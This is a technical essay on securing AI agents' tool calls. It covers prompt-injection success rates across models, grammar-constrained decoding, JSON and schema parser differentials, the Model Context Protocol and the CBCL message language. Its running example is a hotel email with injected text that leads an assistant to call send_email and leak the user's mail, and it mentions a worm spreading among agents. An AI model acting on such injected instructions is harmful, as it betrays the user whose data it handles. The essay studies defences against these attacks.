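| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% with 1 attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% with 1 attempt, 78.6% with 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, without safeguards | 7.03% with 1 attempt |
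| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. For example, Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 in coding, but it may have faced stronger attacks. Additional safeguards cut its attack success rate to 2.09%. Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface still had a 57.1% attack success rate after 200 attempts, even with safeguards.

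The results for Opus 4.5 show why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that some cases resisted nearly every attack while others were easy to attack. An average over single attempts hides the vulnerable cases, which an attacker can search for.

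Opus 5 passed all 129 browser scenarios, but it could still have a small failure rate, because a model that failed in 2% of such scenarios would have about a 7% chance of passing them all.

Later models have matched or improved on this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

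OpenAI reported scores for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) lists them as 99.99% against direct attacks on the model's instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests longer office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result is still a reason not to generalize from the browser tests to every kind of work.

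### Labels that are usually obeyed

When a parser enforces a type, the rest of the program can rely on it. For example, later code doesn't have to check that a field holds a date if it always does. But if the field holds a date only 98% of the time, later code has to check every value, as it would without the type.

The application that runs the assistant's tool calls is in the second position. Suppose it receives a `send_email` call from a model that resists 98% of injections in tests. The application can't tell from that figure whether this particular call came from the user's request or from the hotel's email. If the call could do serious harm, the application needs to check it just as it would have before the model was trained to respect labels.

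The training is still worth having because it prevents accidents like the unwanted confirmation, defeats many casual attacks, and reduces how often other safeguards are needed. But a good score doesn't make it safe to give the assistant a tool that would be dangerous if the labels failed.

A chat template provides a narrower but much firmer guarantee. The library can keep the hotel's text inside a tool message, whatever the text says and whichever model reads it. Ordinary software can therefore act on the label with certainty, for instance by withholding `send_email` while a stranger's message is in the context, even though the model usually, but not always, respects the label.

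## Grammar-constrained decoding and structured outputs

Software can guarantee the form of a model's tool calls, just as a chat template guarantees the layout of its context. The program that runs the model can check each token against the developer's schema for those calls before adding it to the output. This technique, called constrained decoding, puts a formal-language recognizer between the model and the application. Vendors offer it under names such as "structured outputs" and "strict" tool use.

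### How masking works

In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine first compiles the schema into a grammar and then compiles the grammar into an automaton, such as a finite-state machine. The automaton reads the output as it is generated. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, the engine blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid output, and the software picks from the rest.

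Write *p*(*v* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to token *v* after the text *x*. Let *m*(*v*) be 1 if the output can still become a valid string after *v*, and 0 if it can't. The new probability is

*p*′(*v* | *x*) = *m*(*v*) *p*(*v* | *x*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Willard and Louf (2023) call *m* a mask in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*.

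Suppose the assistant has read the hotel's email and must now write a call to `read_email`, `add_event` or `send_email`. After `{"name": "`, the mask permits only tokens that begin one of those three names. If the model writes `add`, only one tool fits, so the grammar fixes everything up to the opening quotation mark of the date, apart from optional spaces. The model then writes `2027-03-`, and its candidates for the next token might be these:

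| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `14` | 0.60 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `15` | 0.09 | Yes | 0.12 |
| `1` | 0.06 | Yes, because another digit can follow | 0.08 |
| `14th` | 0.20 | No | 0 |
| `45` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.75, so the engine divides each token's probability by 0.75. The wrong day, `15`, is still permitted and becomes more likely. After `14`, the only valid character is a closing quotation mark. Inside the title, the mask permits nearly every token because a title can be any text. The model can end its output only after the last closing brace.

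Willard and Louf work out in advance which tokens each state of the automaton permits, because testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. Finding the mask then takes a single lookup on average, regardless of vocabulary size. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a token as valid in a state if reading its characters leads to a live state, one from which the automaton can still accept.

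### Tokens, symbols and stacks

A grammar is made of symbols such as numbers, names and brackets, and a model's tokens often don't line up with them. In an example from *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026), the output so far is `1`, which could be a complete number or the start of a longer one. If the next token is `+`, the number ends and an operator begins. Willard and Louf consider the Python text `def f` followed by the token `oo(`, which completes the name `foo` and opens a bracket. In the calendar call, one token might close the date and add the comma after it. The engine must therefore follow each token character by character, sometimes across several symbols.

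An engine that handles these boundaries badly may block tokens the model would normally use and force it to spell the same text in an unusual way. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can significantly reduce the accuracy of the model's answers.

The three calls in the hotel example have a fixed depth, so a finite-state machine can check them. But a schema can also be recursive. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* includes one for web pages in which every element may contain a list of further elements. The tokens allowed after a closing brace then depend on which elements are still open, so the engine needs a stack. A stack can grow without limit, so no table can list a mask for every possible stack.

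Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that the engine can judge most tokens from the top of the stack alone, because they stay within the current grammar rule or start a new one inside it. The engine needs to look further down only when a token finishes the rule and continues beyond it. With a JSON grammar, this applied to 1,134 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, or less than 1%, and analyzing what can follow each rule reduced the number to 120. These and other improvements cut the average time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018.

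Constrained decoding is harder for agents because the valid arguments depend on which tool is called, and each request may offer different tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that permits ordinary text until the model writes a marker for a particular tool, then switches to that tool's grammar and switches back when the call is complete. The engine compiled the grammars for a set of realistic function calls in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than 1,000.

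### Four practices with one name

People use "structured output" for several different things. According to Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, the loose meaning covers any way of getting formatted text from a model, and the strict meaning covers only constrained decoding. The differences matter to an application that relies on the result:

| Practice | Guarantee | Remaining problems |
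|---|---|---|
| Asking for JSON in the prompt | None | Broken syntax, extra text, missing fields |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON syntax | Missing or invented fields, wrong types |
| Strict schema mode | The schema's fields and types | Wrong values |
| Checking after generation | The application uses only output that passes | Repeated failures and retries |

Asking a model for a format in the prompt works fairly well when the format is simple. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model with no grammar engine satisfied 90% of a set of function-call schemas, but only 13% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields. In Dong and colleagues' test, a larger Llama model without masking wrote syntactically correct function calls only 62% of the time, often failing because it added explanations or used the wrong type. Masking raised the rate to 100%.

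JSON mode guarantees valid JSON, but not that the output contains the fields an application needs. For example, `{"event": "hotel"}` is valid JSON, but it is useless to a calendar that needs a date and a title. OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023 and added schema enforcement in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). JSON mode is always on for OpenAI's function calls, but developers have to request strict mode to enforce the schema.

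Developers who use JSON mode must also ask for JSON in the prompt. Otherwise the model may write whitespace until it reaches its length limit, because JSON permits any amount of it between elements. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who warned that failures in JSON mode and strict mode are "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

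Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers. With strict mode, the tool receives the number `2` instead of the `"two"` or `"2"` that the model might otherwise write. Google's *Structured output* describes a similar feature for Gemini models.

OpenAI also offers custom tools, which take text instead of JSON. The developer can leave this text unconstrained, or require it to match a regular expression or a grammar written in the notation of Lark, a parsing library. Such a grammar could prevent a database tool from deleting data.

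Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions to strict mode. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, its refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches the length limit, the application gets only the beginning of a valid string. Masking keeps a valid ending possible but doesn't guarantee that the model reaches it. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee capitalization in values from a fixed list. If the schema permits `Conversation topic 3`, the model may return `Conversation Topic 3`, and the API won't report an error.

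These exceptions are a reason to keep validating output after generation, even in strict mode. Validation can also enforce rules that the schema can't express, such as that a guest's check-out date must be later than the check-in date.

### Unsupported schema features

JSON Schema, the standard notation for these schemas, has many features that vendors don't enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI differ on several of them:

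| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | Not supported | Supported |
| Minimum and maximum values for numbers | Not supported | Supported |
| Patterns for strings | Simple regular expressions | Supported |
| Limits on the number of items in a list | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Supported |
| Optional fields | At most 24 across all strict schemas in a request | Only as required fields that may be null |
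| Fields that the schema doesn't name | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI supports patterns and limits on numbers and lists, but not on fine-tuned models. Anthropic doesn't support limits on string length, and OpenAI doesn't list them as supported.

Both companies return an error if a strict schema uses an unsupported feature, which is safer than accepting a rule and not enforcing it. Databricks' *Structured outputs* warns that the company's service doesn't enforce length or size limits on lists and objects. A developer using that service who wants to limit an email to one recipient has to check the call after the model generates it.

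Anthropic's ban on recursion is inconvenient, but LangSec supporters should approve of it because it caps the depth of nesting, which makes the valid outputs a regular language.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also change how often the model produces each valid output. Suppose the hotel writes "2 nights in March, exact date to follow", and the date field accepts either a date or the word `none`. Without a mask, 90% of the model's outputs start with `2`, usually to copy the hotel's phrase, and only 1% of those are valid dates. The other 10% are `none`, which is valid.

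Without a mask, 900 of 1,000 outputs start with `2`, but only 9 of those are valid. The other 100 outputs are `none`, which is also valid. A developer who kept only the valid outputs would therefore get a date in 9 of 109 cases, or about 8%. With a mask, the model still starts with `2` 90% of the time, because both openings can lead to a valid string. The mask then blocks the hotel's phrase, so the model has to complete a date without the information to get it right.

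The mask goes wrong because it considers only whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely it is. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that the model, continuing *x* without a mask, ends with a valid string. To match the model's own distribution over valid outputs, the software should pick token *v* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*v* | *x*) × *c*(*xv*)

where *xv* is the text after adding *v*. For the hotel's date this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for `2` and 0.1 × 1 for `none`. Plain masking replaces both values of *c* with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through a case with 17 valid strings that the model considers equally likely. Only one of them starts with 0, but masking produces it half the time instead of one time in 17.

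Generating without a mask and discarding invalid output would give the right distribution, but in the hotel example it would take about nine attempts to get each valid output. Researchers have found corrections that need less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an earlier method that approximates *c*, and itself proposes a form of repeated random sampling. *AdapTrack* (2025) lets the software go back and choose again, depending on how much probability the mask has removed.

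Good prompts also help, because masking distorts little if the model would have written a valid string anyway. Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the required format to the system prompt. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return in that case. In an agent, an invented date is worse than broken JSON in one respect, because the application would detect the broken JSON.

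### Speed, coverage and accuracy

Masking now adds little delay for ordinary schemas, partly because the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model. Dong and colleagues measured 6.2 milliseconds per token without masking and 6.3 with it. For tool calls, Li and colleagues' newer engine stayed within 6% of unconstrained speed.

Some engines generate tokens faster than the model alone. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, they can insert it without running the model. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues found that the Guidance engine took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone. Another engine, Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds per token after 3.5 seconds of compilation.

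Large grammars are still difficult. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) observes that two grammars for the same language can require very different amounts of work from an engine. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that a grammar treats alike, which reduced a leading engine's overhead by a factor of 9 to 45.

Geng and colleagues also tested how many real schemas the engines could handle. The table shows the share of schemas for which the output complied:

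| System | Function calls | 30 to 100 fields | 100 to 500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI used its own model, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its low scores came mainly from rejecting schemas. It accepted only 9% of the largest ones, but its output complied with all the schemas in that 9%. These results date from early 2025, and vendors have since extended their support, as Google reports in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

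An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar permitted some invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. An application that relied on XGrammar to enforce those features could have received arguments its programmer had ruled out. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect output. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* uses computer-checked proof to address the need for correct engines.

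Evidence on how constrained decoding affects answer quality is mixed. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which formats such as JSON made models worse at reasoning. Will Kurt replied that the study's prompts and schemas were poor. When Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, every constrained decoding engine matched or beat the unconstrained model. The best engine raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 80.1% to 83.8%, and on each of the other two tasks by a little over three percentage points.

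In that test, the model wrote its reasoning in one field and then the answer in the next. The order matters because the model can use only what it has already written. Anthropic's API puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation field would come after a required answer, too late to improve it.

Model size may also matter. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that well-matched constraints helped a small model write code more than they helped a large one. For current frontier models, the main benefit of constraints is probably reliable formatting rather than better reasoning. *The Structured Output Benchmark* therefore scores values for correctness as well as for fit with the schema.

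### The user's call and the attacker's call

Strict tool use guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the tool's name is one the developer provided. This removes some dangers. Suppose the function behind `send_email` also accepts a `bcc` argument, which the developer left out of the schema. An unconstrained model could add that field, and code that doesn't check for extra fields could pass it on, sending a hidden copy of the message. In strict mode, the mask blocks the field. Strict types also leave attackers fewer parser bugs to exploit, as von Hippel and Miyazono point out.

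Now suppose the hotel's email contains an injection that asks for the user's correspondence. In outline, the grammar for the next call is:

```
call → "read_email" message
     | "add_event"  date title
     | "send_email" address text
```

The user's `add_event` call and the attacker's `send_email` call both belong to the language the grammar defines. The engine computes its mask from the grammar and the output so far. The mask does not depend on whose request led to the call, so the engine permits both, including the one the user did not authorize.

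Masking can even make the attacker's call more likely. Suppose a valid call has *n* tokens, and the permitted tokens at each step have total probabilities *Z*₁, *Z*₂, ..., *Z*ₙ. Then

probability with masking = probability without masking / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × ... × *Z*ₙ)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so masking never makes a valid call less likely in the same context. If a weak model follows an injection but would have formatted the call incorrectly, strict mode corrects the format of the attacker's call just as it would for a legitimate one.

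### Removing a tool for one turn

A grammar that omits `send_email` does stop the attack, because the model can't write that call, however persuasive the email is. Like a parameterized query, this protects against inputs nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on which model the developer uses.

The interfaces for this already exist. XGrammar's *OpenAI Tool Call Schema* lists settings that forbid tool calls, let the model choose whether to make one, require at least one call, or force a particular tool. The `allowed_tools` setting limits the model to a chosen set of tools for the current turn. For the hotel errand, the application could allow only `read_email` at first, and only `add_event` once the email is in the context. It should still let the model write an ordinary reply, so the model can tell the user if the email contains no date.

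The application should also refuse to run any other tool. This check gives the same protection against `send_email`, even if the grammar engine has a bug or the vendor doesn't offer per-turn limits.

As with a call fixed in advance, the developer or the user must know which tools the task needs before the model reads the email. If the model chooses afterward, the attacker can influence the choice. OpenAI's tool search, for example, lets the model load rarely used tools during a task. This saves context space but isn't a security limit, because the model can still load a dangerous tool.

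The task must also be possible without the removed tool. If the user asks the assistant to read the hotel's email and reply to it, `send_email` has to stay in the grammar after the model has read the email. Even in the simpler errand, an injection can change the title of the calendar entry. If other people can see the calendar, the attacker might use the title to show them private information.

Changing the grammar between turns used to take a lot of computation. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, each request drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but the engine could reuse 95.6% of the parts. Anthropic's API must compile a new grammar when the set of tools changes, which delays the first request. It keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use, so the delay would be rare in an application with a few fixed stages.

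On Anthropic's API, strict mode also covers only the tools that the developer marks as strict, up to 20 per request. The schema for the model's final answer doesn't apply to its tool calls.

### The schema as an input

A grammar engine is itself a program that takes input, and the schemas it receives can be very hard to compile. Anthropic says that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. If the doublings all compounded, 24 optional fields would make that part almost 17 million times larger. Fields that accept several types are especially hard to compile, so Anthropic allows at most 16 of them. It also stops any compilation after 180 seconds. OpenAI limits a schema to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting.

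These limits are necessary because even ordinary schemas can take a long time to process. Geng and colleagues found that Outlines often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for schemas with common features, such as a maximum number of items in a list. A hostile schema could exploit this slowness to tie up a server that many customers share. The risk is greatest where outsiders supply the schemas, for example when a company runs models for its customers or an agent loads tools made by other companies.

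LangSec's advice applies here almost unchanged. The service should accept a small, well-defined subset of JSON Schema, reject everything else before compiling it, and cap the time and memory for each schema. Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of this.

A schema can also expose private information. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages and doesn't give them the same protection for health information, so it tells developers to keep patients' information out of field names and lists of permitted values. A developer might accidentally break this rule by listing each patient's email address in the schema to make a clinic assistant's `send_email` tool safer.

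## Making every component read a call the same way

A grammar engine can force a model to write a valid `add_event` call, but several other programs usually handle the call before it reaches the calendar. These programs often come from different companies and use different parsers, so tool calls can have parser differentials, just as security certificates do. But tool calls are much easier to specify than emails, because the developer already has a schema for them.

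### From the model to the tool

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, list the software that may parse or rewrite one call on its way to the tool:

| Software | What it does with the call |
|---|---|
| The provider's API, or the program that runs the model | Turns the model's text into a tool call |
| Gateway | Translates between different providers' formats |
| Client library | Parses the call for the application |
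| Agent framework | Looks up the tool and often checks the arguments against its schema |
| Permission check | Decides whether the call may run, and logs the decision |
| Tool server | Reads the arguments and runs the tool |

Suppose a company lets its assistant send email only to colleagues. The permission check reads the address in a `send_email` call and approves the call. The tool server then reads the same text and sends the message. The company's rule works only if both programs find the same address. If they find different addresses, the log will also be wrong, because it records the call as the permission check read it.

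The permission check reads a text *x* as the call *C*(*x*), and the tool server reads it as the call *T*(*x*). The check is reliable if, for every *x*, either *C*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) or at least one of the two programs rejects *x*. Rejection by either program is safe because the tool then doesn't run.

Programmers can easily miss differences in how components read a call. Sassaman and colleagues observed that different implementations of a protocol tend to become "mutually intelligible dialects", whose differences don't show in ordinary exchanges. A company could run an agent for months without noticing that two of its parsers interpret some calls differently.

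### What JSON leaves open

JSON's grammar is small and deterministic context-free, so it should be an easy format to agree on. But Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard for JSON, leaves several choices to each parser:

| Feature | What parsers may do |
|---|---|
| Two fields with the same name | Many keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return all the values |
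| The order of fields | Some show it to the program and others don't |
| Very large or precise numbers | Each parser may limit range and precision |
| Incomplete Unicode characters | Programs may disagree about a string's length, or crash |
| Characters written as escape codes | A program that compares names before decoding them may treat one name as two |
| Text that isn't valid JSON | A parser may accept extensions to the format |
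| Long or deeply nested text | Each parser may set its own limits |

Programs can read the same number differently even without an attacker. Most software stores numbers in a format with 53 bits of precision, so parsers agree exactly only on integers between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1. That format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 (9,007,199,254,740,993) exactly, so one program may round it to 9,007,199,254,740,992 while another keeps the original. If the number identifies a customer, the two programs will refer to different people. Developers can avoid this by sending long identifiers as strings.

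Names can repeat because the standard only recommends, with the word "should", that they be unique. In internet standards, programmers may ignore a "should" if they have a good reason. ECMA-404, a second standard for the same format, is looser on this point. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), a reader reported the difference as an error in October 2025, and an editor rejected the report the next day.

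The standard also requires programs that produce JSON to follow the grammar exactly, but allows programs that parse it to accept text outside the grammar. This is Postel's advice again, with the same risk of parser differentials.

The drawback of making unique names part of the grammar is that the language would no longer be deterministic context-free. If a machine with one stack and no guessing could recognize objects with exactly two fields and different names, swapping its yes and no answers would let it recognize those with identical names. But no machine with one stack can do that when names can be any length, because the stack returns the letters of the first name in reverse order.

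A schema that lists all the permitted names solves this problem, because a finite-state machine then only has to track which names it has already seen. For *n* names, this takes 2ⁿ states if the fields can come in any order, but only *n* + 1 if the order is fixed. With 20 fields, that is 1,048,576 states versus 21. Real programs would keep a list of names instead, but the count shows how much a fixed order simplifies the language.

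### What a schema leaves open

In May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *JSON Schema* (2026) described a schema as a grammar for "a language of JSON documents" and a validator as an acceptor, or recognizer. By August, the draft had changed "documents" to "values", which is more accurate because a validator usually receives data that a parser has already processed. If the parser dropped a repeated field or rounded a number, the validator can't detect the change.

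Validators can also differ in how they handle the data they do receive. Unless a developer sets `additionalProperties` to false, a schema allows fields it doesn't define. One program may ignore such a field, while another passes it on to the tool.

Default values can also cause programs to read the same call differently. When a call leaves out an optional field, one program may use the schema's default while another uses a default in its own code. The `default` keyword doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't affect whether an object is valid and validators don't have to fill in the missing value.

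*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, 2022) defines two meanings for the `format` keyword, in separate vocabularies. `format` is only a label in one, while the validator enforces it in the other. If the `date` field in `add_event` has the format `date`, a validator that treats this as a label will accept `next Tuesday`, but one that enforces it won't. The developer can avoid the ambiguity by writing an explicit pattern for the date.

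### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects AI applications to tool servers, often written by other companies. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries, a fourfold increase that year.

MCP messages are JSON. Every tool has a name and a schema for its arguments, usually with a description in English. The table combines rules from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

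| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Servers validate all of them | A closed schema, recommended only for tools without arguments |
| Schema version | All programs support JSON Schema 2020-12 | Using that version rather than another |
| Schema complexity | Programs don't automatically fetch parts of a schema from the network | Limits on nesting, size or checking time |
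| Tool names | Every tool has one | A restricted set of characters, and no repeats within a server |
| Results | Structured results follow the output schema, if there is one | Having an output schema, and checking results against it |

A server can satisfy the requirement to validate all arguments and still accept fields its schema doesn't define, because the schema can be open. The specification's own example of a weather tool requires a `location` field and doesn't forbid others.

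MCP's designers have followed LangSec's advice on schema versions. *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect*, an MCP proposal, made 2020-12 the default for schemas that don't name a version. If a schema names a version that a program doesn't support, the program must return an error instead of guessing.

The Model Context Protocol has made tool schemas more expressive. According to its *Key Changes* (2026), a tool's schema may now use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12. The proposal behind this change, *JSON Schema 2020-12*, was meant to support more powerful rules, such as requiring a value to match at least one of several schemas. Developers can now describe valid calls more exactly, but programs that check them must implement a larger language correctly.

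MCP's clearest protection against parser differentials is a rule that copies of the same data must match. Load balancers, firewalls and logging tools often need the name of the tool being called, and parsing the JSON takes time, so clients now copy the name, and sometimes individual arguments, into the headers of the web request. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that reads the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it, so that components don't rely on "different sources of truth". The proposal for this rule, the Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, also warns against trusting headers in security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them.

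This is a sound LangSec rule, but it only requires one server to compare two copies. If the permission check and the tool server each parse the body, they can still get different results.

### One schema and one parse

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that when components read a call differently, the call that runs can differ from the one a permission check approved. Of the defenses they tested, only parsing each call once and passing on the parsed call prevented this.

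LangSec principles lead to much the same design. The tool's developer writes one closed schema, and every program uses the same version of it. The first program to receive the call reads all of it before anything acts on any part. It rejects any call with repeated names, numbers outside the exact range, incomplete characters or undeclared fields. It doesn't try to repair the call, because the model can write it again. The permission check and the tool then receive only the parsed call, not the original text.

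*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) already provides some of this strictness. It defines a restricted version of JSON that forbids repeated names and incomplete characters and requires UTF-8 encoding.

Inside one program, passing on the parsed call is easy. But if the tool runs on another computer, the application has to turn the call back into text, and the server has to parse that text. The application should therefore use a canonical form, in which there is only one way to write each call. For JSON, this means a fixed order of fields, no optional spaces, and one spelling for every number and string. With the fields in alphabetical order, the hotel call becomes:

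```json
{"arguments":{"date":"2027-03-14","title":"Check-in, Hotel Aurora"},"name":"add_event"}
```

A canonical form also gives every program a simple test. Let *P*(*x*) be the call that a program reads from the text *x*, and let *S* be the function that writes a call in canonical form. The program accepts *x* only if

*S*(*P*(*x*)) = *x*

Suppose two programs, with parsers *P*₁ and *P*₂, both accept *x*. Then *S*(*P*₁(*x*)) and *S*(*P*₂(*x*)) are the same text. Since *S* writes different calls as different texts, *P*₁(*x*) and *P*₂(*x*) are the same call. If one parser had dropped a repeated field or rounded a number, its program would have written back a different text and rejected the call.

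This test avoids the hard problem of proving that two parsers agree on every input. It requires every program to implement *S* correctly, but writing a call in one fixed way is much easier than handling everything a tolerant parser might accept.

Strictness causes some inconvenience, because when a tool's developer adds a field, programs with the old schema will reject calls that use it. But that failure is visible and easy to fix, whereas a permission check that silently ignored the new field would approve calls after checking only part of each one.

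### CBCL

O'Connor designed *CBCL*, short for Common Business Communication Language, around these principles from the start. Its messages are nested lists in parentheses, a notation from the programming language Lisp. A simple message begins with one of eight core words, such as `tell`, `ask` or `reply`, followed by a recipient and some content:

```
(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

Eight words aren't enough for every purpose, so agents can add vocabularies called dialects. A dialect consists of templates that translate new words into core messages. In slightly simplified notation, a travel dialect could define `check-in` like this:

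```
(extend check-in (date hotel)
  (tell @calendar
    (new-event :date date :title "Check-in" :place hotel)))
```

An agent that has installed the dialect could then receive

```
(lang travel (check-in "2027-03-14" "Hotel Aurora"))
```

and expand it into

```
(tell @calendar
  (new-event :date "2027-03-14" :title "Check-in" :place "Hotel Aurora"))
```

The definition of a dialect is itself a CBCL message, so one agent can teach it to another, and the same parser reads both definitions and ordinary messages. This avoids a second parser for attackers to target, but it also means that a stranger can send an agent new vocabulary. Before installing a dialect, an agent therefore checks three rules:

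1. No template may use itself, either directly or through other templates. If `ping` expands to `pong` and `pong` expands to `ping`, the agent rejects both.
2. Every dialect must declare limits on its resources. These can't exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking time.
3. No dialect may redefine the eight core words.

Adding dialects could still have made the language harder to parse, because a parser for two combined deterministic context-free languages may have to guess which grammar applies. In CBCL, the word `lang` and the dialect's name come first, so the parser can select the right grammar before it reads the rest. This works only if every dialect has a unique name. An agent therefore identifies each dialect by a cryptographic fingerprint and rejects a new dialect if its name matches an installed dialect's but its fingerprint differs.

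O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the design in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Fifty show that the language stays deterministic context-free as agents add dialects. Others show that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the messages the formal grammar allows, so two parsers with this property can't disagree about which messages are valid.

The proofs apply to the Lean version and to a parser extracted from it. Developers would normally use a separate version written in Rust. O'Connor tested that version against the extracted parser, and the tests are good evidence that the two agree, but they don't prove it.

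CBCL also has a canonical form, which is used only for signing and fingerprinting messages. It puts each string's length before the string, and such length fields take it outside the context-free languages. O'Connor's result still holds, because it concerns CBCL's ordinary notation. Even a careful LangSec design may therefore need a second format.

On an Apple M4 processor, the Rust version parses a simple message in 78 nanoseconds and a message in a dialect in 130. Parsing and checking a simple message takes 386 nanoseconds in total. This delay would be negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write a single token.

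### What CBCL can't express

The limits on templates rule out some useful patterns. O'Connor gives four examples:

- flattening a nested list of any depth
- making one field depend on another, as a checksum does
- adding up the items on an invoice
- checking that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation

A travel dialect therefore couldn't compare the check-in and check-out dates. As with JSON schemas, that check needs ordinary code, which every agent's developers would have to write the same way.

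*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) allows more computation. Its system lets several parties keep a shared record, such as a document that needs several approvals, under rules that each party checks on its own computer. The rules come in a canonical JSON file with a closed grammar, so a misspelled field makes the whole file invalid. An entry's contents must match a regular language before any rule reads them. The rules can add up a list or compare an entry with earlier ones, but a loop's length must be known before it starts, so every check eventually finishes, though Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that it may not finish quickly.

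O'Connor compares CBCL with MCP unevenly, judging MCP by the arbitrary code its tools can run but CBCL only by its parser and template system. An agent that receives a CBCL message can also run arbitrary code. As plain text, MCP's JSON messages belong to the same deterministic context-free class as CBCL's.

### Instructions inside quotation marks

O'Connor makes a stronger claim about prompt injection: that because CBCL keeps dialect definitions separate from message content, an agent's parser "never conflates instructions with data". He offers this as an answer to ClawWorm, a worm that spread among agents because their language models couldn't distinguish the owner's instructions from other text.

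The claim is true of the parser. Text inside quotation marks can't define a dialect or turn into a core word, whatever it contains. But one of O'Connor's own examples asks an agent called `@reasoner` to act on a quoted string:

```
(ask @reasoner "Compute optimal path")
```

The parser treats the string as data, but the message is pointless unless the agent that receives it follows the string as an instruction. If that agent is a language model, it reads the quoted English the same way it reads any other English, so a hotel could send a valid `tell` message whose quoted text contains an injection.

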